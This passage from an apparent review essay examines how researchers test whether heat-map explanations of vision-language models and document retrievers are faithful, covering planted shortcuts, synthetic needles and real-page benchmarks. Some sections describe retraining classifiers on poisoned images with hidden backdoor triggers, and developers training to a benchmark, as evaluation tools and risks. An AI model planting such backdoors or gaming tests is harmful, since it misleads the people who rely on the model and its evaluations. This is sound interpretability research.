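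These scores measure faithfulness only if the network uses the sphere to answer. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, whose answers can be read only from the object itself. The heat maps scored much the same on these questions, which the researchers took as confirmation. The check is partly circular, because it uses heat maps to justify a test of heat maps. Recolouring the sphere, then another object, and checking whether the answer changed would have given independent evidence. Questions that involve several objects are harder to test because there is more than one way to decide which objects are relevant, so the benchmark provides alternative masks for them.

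*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the model uses instead of assuming it. The dataset has 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program can redraw any bird without its beak, and the resulting fall in the model's score is the measure of the beak's importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing the beak doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of image, as covering it with a grey rectangle would.

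Hesse and colleagues are careful about calling these measurements "ground truth", because removing one part at a time assumes that the model handles each part separately. That assumption may be false, for example when either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify the species.

### One question, two models

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, train two models to follow different rules. Their images are square grids of coloured shapes, some sparse and some dense. A typical question is "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" The blue pentagons left of the circle are the targets, the circle is the anchor, and all other objects are distractors. Some questions ask instead whether a target exists, and some have two or three anchors.

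The two models share an architecture, MDETR, which takes an image and a text together, and differ only in their training data. Both learn to locate the objects that a question names and then to answer it. In the "pure" dataset, the program also places blue pentagons where they should not count, such as to the right of the circle. When there are several anchors, it places a blue pentagon where all but one of the conditions hold, so a model must use every anchor to be sure of the right count. In the shortcut dataset, every blue pentagon lies inside the valid region, so a model can always answer correctly by counting all of them.

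Suppose a scene has four blue pentagons to the left of the red circle, and the pure version adds two more to the right. The correct answer is 4 in both versions. If each model follows its intended rule, the results are:

| | Spatial model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, shortcut scene | 4 | 4 |
| What a faithful map highlights, shortcut scene | Four pentagons and the circle | Four pentagons |
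| Answer, pure scene | 4 | 6 |
| What a faithful map highlights, pure scene | The four left pentagons and the circle | All six pentagons |

The trained models behaved broadly as intended. The spatial model scored between 98% and 100% on every kind of question in the pure dataset. The shortcut model scored 100% on its own dataset but only 49% on the pure one. It still correctly answered every question there about a single kind of object, such as "Is there any red circle?", and between 80% and 100% of the questions that compare counts.

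Belsare and colleagues then ran three methods that produce maps. DIME separates the contributions of the image, the text and their interaction. MultiSHAP hides many combinations of patches and words to estimate how much each pairing contributes. They used a gradient-based version of the third method, MultiViz. The table shows each model's results on its own dataset, for sparse grids and the kind of question in the example. The scored region consists of the targets and the anchor.

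| Method | Energy share, spatial model | Energy share, shortcut model | IoU, spatial model | IoU, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MultiViz | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The pattern was similar across the other questions. MultiViz's average energy share was about 0.44 for both models, and MultiSHAP's was 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. Belsare and colleagues conclude that widely used methods fail to distinguish a model that reasons about space from one that relies on a shortcut.

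They may well be right, but equal energy shares don't show it. In a shortcut scene, the four pentagons that the shortcut model counts are all targets, so they lie inside the scored region. A perfectly faithful map would therefore have an energy share of 1.00 for either model. A perfect method would also produce matching scores, as MultiViz does, and MultiSHAP's higher score on the shortcut model isn't suspicious.

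The two models differ on pure scenes, where a faithful map of the shortcut model that gave all six pentagons equal value would have an energy share of 4/6, or 0.67, compared with 1.00 for the spatial model. Belsare and colleagues ran the shortcut model on pure scenes, but their full breakdown by type of question covers each model only on its own dataset. The share of the map on the red circle would be an even simpler measure. On either kind of scene, it should be well above zero for the spatial model and zero for the shortcut model.

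Some of the other evidence against the methods is stronger. MultiViz's IoU for the spatial model was at most 0.09 on every type of question, so its maps barely match the objects. When MultiSHAP explained the spatial model, it also highlighted lookalikes on the wrong side of the anchor. Some of that highlighting may be correct, though, because MultiSHAP hides patches at random, and when it hides the red circle, the spatial model may start counting pentagons anywhere in the grid.

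Belsare and colleagues also tested methods that produce a single number for how much the answer depends on image and text together. For the spatial model, this number fell between one anchor and three, from 0.821 to 0.673 for a method called EMAP and from 0.921 to 0.629 for InterSHAP, although they had expected it to rise with more anchors. EMAP also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to the interaction of image and text, which they call a hallucination. This criticism is less convincing, because even a model that just counts blue pentagons has to combine the question, which names the colour and shape, with the image.

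### Planting a shortcut in a larger model

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) plant shortcuts in classifiers built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One classifier takes a handwritten digit and a short text record. In 2% of its inputs, a 3 by 3 marker in the corner of the image signals that the answer is 0. In another 2%, a line beginning "Site:" in the text reveals the answer. A second classifier labels X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and in 6% of the studies a hospital marker printed on the image signals "abnormal".

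The researchers then made the shortcut contradict the rest of the evidence, for example by putting the corner marker on a picture of a 7. The classifiers followed the corner marker in 83% of cases, the "Site:" line in 77% and the hospital marker in 97%. The researchers evaluated explanation methods only on inputs where the classifier followed the shortcut. This is better than knowing a model's rule only on average, because the tester has checked what decided each scored answer.

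The method that Hasić and colleagues propose uses a generative model to make small edits to the input until the prediction changes, then takes the edited region as the explanation. Removing the corner marker from the picture of the 7 changed the prediction from 0 to 7. They compared the located regions with the planted markers by IoU:

| Method | Corner marker | Hospital marker |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that change the prediction | 0.97 | 0.84 |
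| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Input × gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 |

IoU penalises coarse maps heavily when the target is this small. If a method gives one value to each block of 7 by 7 pixels, even the right block has an IoU of only 9/49, or about 0.18, with a 3 by 3 marker. Some of the low scores may therefore come from coarse resolution, and a pointing game would help to check this. The evaluation pools were also small, with 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays before filtering. Still, removing the marker and seeing the answer change is direct evidence that the method found what mattered. The method is slow, taking 45 to 71 seconds per input.

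*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) works on a similar principle. It retrains an ordinary classifier on poisoned images so that a hidden trigger controls the output, then uses the trigger's location to score heat maps.

All these shortcuts sit in one spot, but *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) also tests shortcuts that spread across the image. It puts pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds so that a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image predicts the right label. When the tint drives the answer, the reason is everywhere in the image, so no localisation score can represent it.

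### How firmly is the rule established?

A network trained on data where a rule gives the right answers may still learn a different rule. GridVQA-X's shortcut model may be an example. A model that counted every blue pentagon would overcount whenever one was in the wrong place, and the program puts at least one there. On the pure dataset, it should therefore score 0% on counting questions that have an anchor. The trained model came close on dense grids, scoring between 0% and 6%, but it scored between 8% and 36% on sparse grids. Either it doesn't follow the intended shortcut exactly, or some sparse scenes lack the lookalikes they should contain. Its average of 49% over all questions doesn't show this problem.

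The spatial model's near-perfect score is good evidence that it uses the anchors, because ignoring them would produce wrong answers. But the score doesn't show how the model uses them. It could count the blue pentagons left of the circle, or it could count all the blue pentagons and subtract the ones that aren't left of it. Both procedures give the same answer on every scene, but the second uses the lookalikes.

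Belsare and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that any map crediting a distractor is unfaithful. They argue that changing a distractor cannot change the answer. Removing one cannot, but moving a blue pentagon from the right of the circle to the left does. The argument also concerns the correct answer, which may not be the one the network gives. It therefore supports a narrower standard, that a map meant to show which single objects could be removed to change a correct answer should leave distractors blank. A map of the network's internal steps might reasonably include them.

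Training a model to keep its heat map on the right region doesn't ensure that it stops relying on a shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues compared two ways of using a mask that outlines the clothing. Penalising the model when its heat map strayed outside the mask increased the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This second method worked best against the corner square and strongly predictive backgrounds, which the mask can remove, and less well against the tint. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the scrambled test images, so all the accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated.

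Tests in which the clues conflict are therefore the best available evidence of the rule a model follows. The picture of a 7 with a marker for 0 shows that the marker can override the digit, but not that the classifier ignores the digit altogether. In 17% of such cases, the classifier didn't follow the marker.

### From purpose-built models to general ones

Belsare and colleagues also gave their pure questions to general models. With sparse grids and counting questions like the one about blue pentagons, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 20% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 24%, while the spatial model scored 100%. Some of these errors are miscounts, since Qwen3-VL got only 70% right when the question had no anchor. Nobody knows what rule these models follow on such questions, so the benchmark can't show what a faithful map of them would look like.

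Hasić and colleagues come closer to current systems by starting from Gemma 3, but they replace its written output with a small classifier that reads the last token's vector. They also tried their method on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, with 47 dermatology cases. As the written case descriptions got longer, the image's share of the attribution fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This result is plausible, but it can't be checked without a planted rule. Researchers who explain large models usually have to use deletion tests instead. For example, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) judges explanations of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by removing and restoring the highest-ranked tokens.

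If a method fails on a simple model with a known rule, that is a reason to be wary of it on a large model, but not proof that it will fail there, because performance can depend on details of the architecture. Rao and colleagues found that blurring one kind of gradient map greatly improved its localisation on a network called VGG11. The improvement disappeared on a version of the same network with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values between steps. If one type of layer can make that much difference, a ranking of methods on MDETR is weak evidence about their ranking on Qwen3-VL.

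A more direct approach is to plant the rule in the model being explained. A tester could continue training a copy of ColPali on data in which the correct page for a query always has a small mark in the corner. The test would then put the mark on one page and the queried word on another, and record which page the copy ranks first. When that is the marked page, a faithful map should peak on the mark. The result would apply to the retrained copy rather than the original, but the copy would have the same grid, encoder and scoring formula, unlike a purpose-built model.

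## Do results on synthetic needles carry over to real documents?

On a needle page, the query repeats the needle word, and the program that draws the page determines which patch holds it. Someone searching an annual report types a question, which may share no words with the passage that answers it. A person or another model then has to label which part of the page counts as evidence.

The maps of ColPali and ColQwen2 hit the needle more often when the synthetic pages looked more like print, which is a reason to expect them to work on real pages too. Tests on real pages partly support this, but most of them measure whether a system picks the right paragraph or table, which is much easier than picking the right word.

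### From patches to paragraphs

Georgiou tested similarity maps on BBox-DocVQA, a set of questions about scientific papers in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence. The method combines two programs. DeepSeek-OCR divides the page into text regions such as paragraphs, tables and captions, and a retriever compares the question with the page's patches. Each patch *j* gets one score, its highest similarity to any query token, and each region *r* gets a weighted average of the patches it touches:

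$$p_j=\max_i s_{ij}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{rel}(r)=\frac{\sum_j w_{rj}\,p_j}{\sum_j w_{rj}}$$

The weight $w_{rj}$ is the IoU of the region and the patch. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents a large region from scoring highest merely because it covers more patches.

On the toy page about Kazakhstan's oil, the patch scores are 0.96 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.80 for the blank patch C. Averaging these scores gives 0.96 for a region that covers A and B equally, and 0.88 for one that covers A and C equally. The paper calls averaging its default, but its main experiment gives each region the score of its best patch, so the two regions would tie at 0.96. A cut-off at the 50th percentile then removes lower-scoring regions.

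The table shows how often the retrieved region overlapped the marked evidence with at least a given IoU. The retriever always received the correct page, so these figures don't include errors in finding the page.

| Retriever | IoU ≥ 0.25 (%) | IoU ≥ 0.5 (%) | IoU ≥ 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColQwen3, 4 billion parameters | 84.4 | 59.7 | 35.8 |
| ColQwen3, 8 billion parameters | 83.9 | 59.8 | 36.1 |
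| ColModernVBERT, 250 million parameters | 72.2 | 45.5 | 27.9 |

### What the map adds to the detector

Georgiou compares the 59.7% hit rate with the 6.7% expected from picking one of about 15 regions at random. But the similarity map can only choose among regions that the text detector has already drawn. For 414 of the 1,619 questions, none of those regions overlapped the evidence by half, so the hit rate could not exceed 74.4%.

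How well the map did on the other 1,205 questions depends on what counts as a hit, and the paper isn't consistent about this. Its error analysis treats the 59.7% as the hit rate of the top-ranked region. It counts 652 failures for the smaller ColQwen3, but says that in only 487 of them did none of the selected regions match. The numbers then break down like this:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
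| The right region ranked first | 967 |
| The system kept the right region but ranked another above it | 165 |
| The system dropped the right region | 73 |
| The detector drew no matching region | 414 |

On this reading, the map ranked the right region first in 80% of the cases where there was one to find, which is a strong result. Georgiou attributes 85% of failures to the detector, but that share excludes the 165 questions in the second row. Including them lowers the share to 63%.

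A smaller experiment on 80 questions suggests instead that any kept region can count as a hit, not just the top-ranked one. A looser cut-off, which kept nearly every region, scored 68.8% whether regions took their best patch's score or a weighted average. If only the top-ranked region counted, that choice would probably change at least a few results. If any kept region counts, keeping every region on the page would give the best possible hit rate, and the rate would mostly measure the detector's performance.

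The map would then be useful for identifying text that can be safely discarded. With the smaller ColQwen3, the filter removed 28.8% of the text. According to the error counts, it still kept the right region in 94% of the 1,205 cases, whereas removing the same share at random would keep it in roughly 71%. So even on the less favourable reading, the map seems to contain some information about location on real pages. Shuffling the region scores within each page and reporting the top-ranked region's hit rate would show how much.

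Hit rates for the same model ranged from 78.1% on electrical engineering papers to 28.7% on mathematics. Georgiou suggests that equations and table cells are too small for the patch grid. On economics papers, the hit rate was only 46.7%, yet the system dropped a correct region that was available in just 0.9% of cases, which is evidence against this explanation. The outline of the final box also comes from the detector, so the patches don't affect it.

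### How small a target can the grid resolve?

Patch size matters more when a user sees the heat map itself. Georgiou gives 46% as the share of the touched patches' area that a label of 50 by 20 pixels fills. This figure is not an upper limit, because the proof assumes that the label cuts through patches on all four sides. A label of 56 by 28 pixels that lines up with the grid fills exactly 4 by 2 patches, so its share is 100%, but the formula gives 53%.

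The 50 by 20 pixel label is measured on ColPali's shrunken image. On an A4 page, it would measure about 23 by 13 millimetres. One patch covers 6.6 by 9.3 millimetres of the page, making it nearly two lines of ordinary print tall. Two rows of a table can therefore share a patch and get a single value on the map.

BBox-DocVQA rarely tests this limit. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) points out that the benchmark's boxes mostly surround larger elements such as paragraphs, images and tables. This also makes the hit rates hard to compare with needle accuracy. If ColQwen2's map peaks one patch above the right word, the needle test records a miss, but on a real page that patch usually lies in the same paragraph and counts towards a hit. Scores can therefore be higher on real pages even when the map is no more precise.

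### Who decides where the evidence is?

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is the new name for BBox-DocVQA. Its annotators drew boxes around every complete paragraph, list, table, figure and equation in 80 papers before anyone wrote a question. Two people annotated each paper separately, and a third reviewed any pair of boxes with an IoU below 0.9. Experts then wrote 1,623 questions and chose the regions needed to answer each one.

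People agree much less without such rules. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for document search, annotators marked evidence on real pages, and the average IoU between them was only 0.497. The usual pass mark is 0.5, so a typical annotator scored against a colleague would be borderline. Planted needles avoid this problem, which is one of the strongest arguments for keeping synthetic tests.

The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was the best general model that Yu and colleagues tested on SciEGQA without further training. Given the right pages, it had a mean IoU of 38.9%. Georgiou's retrievers reached 57% on the same questions, but the scores are calculated differently, so the gap doesn't mean the retrievers are better at localisation. Georgiou's formula compares one region with one box. Yu and colleagues penalise every unnecessary box, so one perfect box and one unnecessary one score 50%, and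 more than half of their questions need several regions.

Yu and colleagues also measured how poor localisation affects accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 answered 77.0% of questions correctly from the marked regions, 69.7% from the whole page and 51.3% from crops it had chosen itself.

### Labels from a model's own reaction

Drawing boxes by hand is expensive, so some newer benchmarks find the evidence by covering parts of the page. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, start with existing questions and answers about documents. A layout program divides the page into elements, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL computes the perplexity of the known answer, a number that is low when the model gives each of the answer's *N* tokens a high probability:

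$$\rho=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(t_i)\Bigr)\qquad\qquad \Delta_Q=\ln\rho_{\text{without }Q}-\ln\rho_{\text{full page}}$$

The program masks one element *Q* at a time and labels the element with the largest Δ as the evidence. Suppose the model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.8 on the full page and 0.4 once a table is masked. The perplexity doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, so Δ is ln 2, or 0.69. If masking the page footer doesn't change the probabilities, its Δ is 0. The program discards a question if the largest Δ is below 0.1 or exceeds the second largest by less than 0.1. For sources that already had boxes, it keeps the existing box if its Δ is high enough.

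De Grandis and colleagues tested directly whether this picks the evidence that a person would choose. Three annotators marked the evidence for 100 questions from each source. Before filtering, the automatic label matched theirs in 20% to 95% of cases, depending on the source and the labelling model. After filtering, the match rose to 98.9% on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. It was 88.0% when the researchers also counted as errors all questions whose original answer contained something false or unsupported. By that stricter count, the match was only 74.6% on LongDocURL, whose questions come from long documents.

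So the labels mostly match human judgements, but partly because the filter removes questions that the method would handle poorly. If a page states the answer twice, neither place is necessary, so both get a Δ near zero. A person would accept either place, but the filter removes the question. It also removes many questions whose answers draw on several parts of a page. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about documents that repeat or scatter information, as annual reports often do.

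The label may also reflect a quirk of Qwen2.5-VL. To check this, De Grandis and colleagues repeated the masking with InternVL2.5-8B, which had no part in the labelling. Masking the labelled element lowered the average log-probability of an answer token by 0.71, while masking a random region of the same size lowered it by 0.18. Showing only the labelled element raised it by 0.11. The labelled element was thus usually necessary and sufficient for the second model, though a third model may use different evidence.

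### Right answers with wrong boxes

De Grandis and colleagues tested sixteen models on 10,535 questions from seven sources, asking for an answer and a box around its evidence. They scored the boxes with F1, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of labelled boxes found. Of the five largest models, which have 32 or 38 billion parameters, only Qwen3-VL-32B scored above 35% on any source, and it did so on four of the seven. The table gives simple averages over the sources for some of the models and for another model the researchers trained on their own data.

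| Model | Correct answers (%) | Box F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 40.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 58.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 14.9 |
| VISA-7B, trained to mark its sources | 54.5 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on DocAttriBench | 58.5 | 65.6 |

In the last row, training more than quadrupled the F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, while its answers got slightly worse. Before this training, the model could apparently find much of the evidence well enough to answer, but not report it as a box around a whole layout element. A low box score can therefore come from unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions, not only from a failure to find the evidence.

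*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, with 1,897 questions about PDFs that average 41 pages. An element counts as crucial evidence if a strong model no longer answers correctly when that element is masked. Experts rated the evidence in 200 samples at 4.91 out of 5, but they were shown the evidence first, which is a weaker check than having them mark it independently.

A response earns credit on the main score only if both the answer and the citation are good. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.0 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, although GPT-5.4 scored higher on answers alone (87.1 against 86.1). The best open model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, scored 22.5. Slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5% of the failures. Citations of the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%, and most of the rest were wrong answers.

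Even this score is lenient about location, because a citation passes if it covers at least 60% of the crucial elements or if another model judges that it supports the answer. When only location counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 66.0% of the crucial elements, GPT-5.4 31.0% and Qwen3-VL 11.3%. Some citations to other locations may still be valid, since a long report often gives the same figure twice.

Image quality also accounts for part of the gap between commercial and open models. The Gemini models received the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 received full-size page images, but the open models got pages shrunk to at most 1,024 pixels a side. Small print seems to impair localisation well before it impairs answering. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL, its combined score fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8.

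### Text and image evidence

The synthetic needles are words or black squares, but much of the evidence in real documents is in charts and photographs. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MULTATTNATTRIB*, compared the two kinds of evidence by giving several methods a long document, a question and its answer, and asking for the source. These are F1 scores on their test set, with Qwen3-VL-30B as the underlying model:

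| Method | Text evidence | Image evidence | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for citations | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| MAVIS, which numbers the passages and figures | 0.764 | 0.601 | 0.544 |
| TracLLM, designed for text | 0.712 | 0.373 | 0.541 |
| MultAttnAttrib, which reads selected attention heads | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |

Whether images are harder than text depends on the method. MAVIS and TracLLM do worse on images, but the other two methods do better. The scoring favours images in one respect, because a method only has to identify the right picture, whereas for text it has to quote the right passage at about the right length. The image scoring therefore doesn't test whether a method can locate the answer within a picture, such as the relevant bar in a chart.

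Tran and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much their attention to the evidence fell when the researchers replaced it with content from another document. The top heads for text were mostly different from the top heads for images, which were deeper in the network. The same pattern appeared in three other models. An attention map tuned on word needles could therefore work well on paragraphs but badly on charts.

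### The comparison that would settle it

None of the studies described here scores the same similarity maps on both planted needles and real pages with marked evidence. Zimmermann and Boussard tested ColPali, ColQwen2 and Gemma 3 on synthetic pages, while Georgiou tested ColQwen3 and ColModernVBERT on real ones. *MMLongBench* ran the same models on needle tests and real documents, but it scored their answers, not the locations.

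A useful comparison would change one thing at a time, starting with a needle word in lorem ipsum. The second step would print the same word at the same size and position on a real page. The third would replace the one-word query with a question that the word answers, and the fourth would widen the target from the word to its paragraph. Every step would use the same retrievers and score the raw map, for example by AUC, without a text detector in between. A drop at the second step would mean that real layouts make the maps less accurate, and a drop at the third would mean that matching a word is easier than matching a question. The size of any rise at the fourth would show how much of the success on real pages comes from larger targets.

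Comparing model rankings on synthetic and real pages would require a fair number of models. With ten models and no true relationship, a rank correlation beyond 0.5 in either direction still occurs about one time in seven. Comparing positions requires only one model. ColPali has a weak region near the bottom-left corner on black-square pages, so the test could place evidence inside and outside that region on several hundred real pages. If the map misses the evidence more often inside the region, the synthetic pages have predicted a real failure; otherwise, the weakness may matter only for black squares.

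## What would a standard test of transparency have to include?

Zimmermann and Boussard present their benchmark as a "drop-in evaluation protocol" that quantifies transparency. Localisation is only one part of transparency, and few people could currently use the test in their own work. Neither the paper nor the workshop poster links to the toolkit, and more than a year after publication in October 2025, the code and images don't seem to be publicly available. No other group appears to have reported scores on the benchmark. The paper leaves out some of the settings, so scores from a rebuilt version wouldn't be strictly comparable with the published ones.

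The test also needs the vector of every visual token, which rules out most commercial models. Outsiders can still test those models in other ways, depending on what the provider returns:

| What outsiders can get | What they can test |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Everything described below |
| Vectors for queries and page patches | Similarity maps, and how edits to a page change its score |
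| A page score or word probabilities | Occlusion maps and yes-or-no strips |
| Only a written answer or a ranked list | Pointing, and whether editing the page changes the result |

A standard that covers both open and closed models therefore can't depend on one kind of map.

### What each part of the test prevents

Before running the test, the tester should write down whether the heat map is supposed to show where the queried word is or what the search relied on. That makes it harder to test for the first and then claim the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this for explanations in general, asking that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer and how they will measure its errors.

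A standard test should measure its chance level as well as calculate it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked an older test in which people see example images for a unit in a vision model, then choose which of two new images activates it. They replaced the examples with nearly uninformative ones, which should have reduced accuracy to 50%, but people still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the older study, at 83% against 80%, but it exceeded its measured baseline by less, 23 points against about 26.

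For a needle test, the best such baseline is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It collects cases where explanation methods gave plausible results on untrained networks. An untrained ColPali might well give a lone black square an unusual vector because every other patch is white. If its map peaked on the square in 30% of positions and the trained model's map did so in 40%, training would account for only ten percentage points of the trained model's score.

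Quantus, a shared software library of metrics for explanations, saves each team from writing its own formulas. But Nishankar and colleagues note that researchers still report conflicting results because they choose different datasets, masking thresholds and fill-ins for deleted regions. A standard test would therefore have to include published settings as well as code.

The scoring code also needs to be tested. Kadir and Sonntag recommend checking converted benchmarks with an oracle, a floor, blank images and duplicate answer options. When they audited their own suite of 14 pointing tasks, they flagged three for leaks. For a transparency test, the equivalent is to run the scoring code on a perfect map, a random map and a constant map. This would have shown that the published formula gives a constant map a perfect Rank.

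Which version of the map is scored also matters, because users often see a processed one. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) scored both its experimental heat maps and the ones its software displays, which have the faint background removed. Average precision, which measures how well a map ranks the marked pixels above the rest, was 0.489 for the experimental version and 0.475 for the displayed one. With 368 marked images, that difference could easily be due to chance. ColPali's overlay is smoothed, so it should be checked in the same way.

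### When removing the evidence changes nothing

Even a well-designed intervention can give misleading results. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Covering the racket hardly changes the model's confidence, because the wording already suggests the answer, so a deletion test would give a poor score to a map that correctly highlights the racket.

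Their solution is to remove the highlighted part of the image and the highlighted words, separately and together:

$$\text{synergy}=f(I,T)-f(I^-,T)-f(I,T^-)+f(I^-,T^-)$$

Here *f* is the model's confidence in its answer, *I* is the image, *T* is the text, and a minus sign attached to *I* or *T* means that its highlighted part has been removed. If the model needs both parts, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the text is enough by itself, the result is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The full metric averages this result over larger and larger removals, and does the same while adding parts to an empty input. Across three models, AttnLRP scored better on this metric than two methods designed specifically for vision-language models.

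The metric works for questions that need both the image and the text, but it can penalise a correct map when either alone would be enough, which is the case Ky and colleagues use to criticise deletion tests. In that case, a map that correctly picks out both scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, while one that picks out nothing relevant scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. A needle test can avoid the problem more simply by using an arbitrary word that nothing else in the input reveals.

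### How many random controls?

In one group of Kadir and Sonntag's experiments, steering a random set of attention heads from the same layers had 73% of the effect of steering the heads they had selected. They recommend using many random sets, matched as closely as possible to the set being tested, and adding controls designed to cause general damage.

The number of controls should grow with the number of tests. In one experiment, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* compared heat maps with random maps in 26 tests and found two clear differences. It warns that chance alone would produce about that many. A simple correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, *m*. With *R* random controls, the lowest possible corrected value is

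$$\frac{m}{R+1}$$

Getting this down to 0.05 requires *R* to be at least 20*m* − 1. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 selections of heads. With 20 controls each, no selection could have had a corrected value below 0.57. They used 250 controls for their two strongest selections, which allowed values as low as 0.048, just under the usual threshold.

### A rule that the tester planted

The protocol also needs a model trained to rely on a known cue, such as a retriever trained to follow a planted mark. Some test images should lack the mark, so that the tester can check whether the model depends on it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a classifier on pictures of cats and automobiles, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile picture. The classifier correctly labels 98.0% of marked test images and 63.0% of clean ones.

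On images with a square in the corner, Grad-CAM's peak always landed on the square. On images without the square, the peak still landed in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. Grad-CAM may be right to highlight the empty corner, since a model that relies on the square could treat its absence as a sign of a cat. But a viewer can't tell from the map alone whether it is correct or broken. Running the test with the square present, absent and moved would help to distinguish the two.

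### The protocol filled in

A hypothetical insurer wants to test the heat maps in its search tool for scanned claim files. The retriever uses late interaction and accepts pages of varying size. It cuts each page into 16-pixel patches and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which covers a 32-pixel square. A test page of 896 by 1,152 pixels therefore has 28 by 36 tokens, or 1,008. At eight pixels per letter, a four-letter word fits in one square.

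| Item | Failure it prevents | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claims | Presenting evidence of place as evidence of use | Place: the peak contains the queried word. Use: removing the word lowers the page's score more than changing another cell |
| Patch alignment | Misses that come from words straddling two cells | One word per 32-pixel cell, then a second run with every word moved by half a cell |
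| Position sweep | An average that hides a weak corner | 100 word pairs in each of 1,008 cells |
| Chance levels | Credit for luck or for an odd-looking needle | 0.1% for the peak and 0.5 for AUC, plus a sweep with random weights |
| Several metrics on one grid | A ranking that depends on cell size or on one formula | Accuracy, AUC and the needle's lead over the next-best cell, on the full grid and on one of 14 by 18 |
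| Intervention | A correct location that had no effect on the search | Replace the needle with the distractor, then record the page's score and its rank among 1,000 others |
| Random controls | A lucky or unlucky comparison | At least 159 for each of eight planned tests |
| Known rule | A map that highlights the query word whatever the model used | A copy trained to rank stamped pages first, with the stamp present, absent and moved |
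| Real pages | Success that is limited to drawn pages | 300 claim forms, with two people marking the evidence separately |

The position sweep needs 100,800 images for each kind of page, which would take about 11 hours at the speed Faysse and colleagues measured for ColPali. Running 159 controls on a sample of 200 pages would add about three and a half hours per test. The whole protocol might occupy one machine for several days, which is practical for a company but a lot for someone who only wants to compare two heat maps. For the real pages, the insurer can use Georgiou's conversion to match the marked boxes to the grid. With 300 pages, a hit rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points.

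A standard test should report each result separately. Suppose the map's peak is on the right word in 90% of cases, but removing that word changes the page's rank in only 30%. Staff could use the map to find the word, but not to learn why the page came up. Averaging the two results into a single transparency score of 60% would hide this difference.

### How a standard could stop working

Publishing the program that draws the pages lets other teams repeat the test, but it also lets developers train on as many of those pages as they like. Keeping the final words and fonts secret would help only a little, because a model trained on the public version would have been trained on almost the same task. Testing on real pages as well is a better safeguard. If a new model does much better on drawn pages but no better on real claim forms, its developers have probably trained it for the test.

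An easier way to get a perfect score on the word datasets is to run character recognition on the page and colour in the queried word. The resulting map would not depend on the retriever. Even the intervention might not reveal this, because the retriever may have used that word. The copy with the planted rule would reveal it, because the stamp determines that copy's ranking while the map still highlights the word. I'd also include this text search as a baseline, because a heat map that finds words no better than text search needs some other justification.

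Tuning can also be legitimate. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training objective that sharpens maps made by comparing visual tokens with words in the model's vocabulary. In tests on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, it also improved pointing without reducing accuracy on questions about images. The training may have improved what the tokens represent. To find out whether the models also rely more on the highlighted patches, a tester would have to compare the effects of removing those patches before and after the training.

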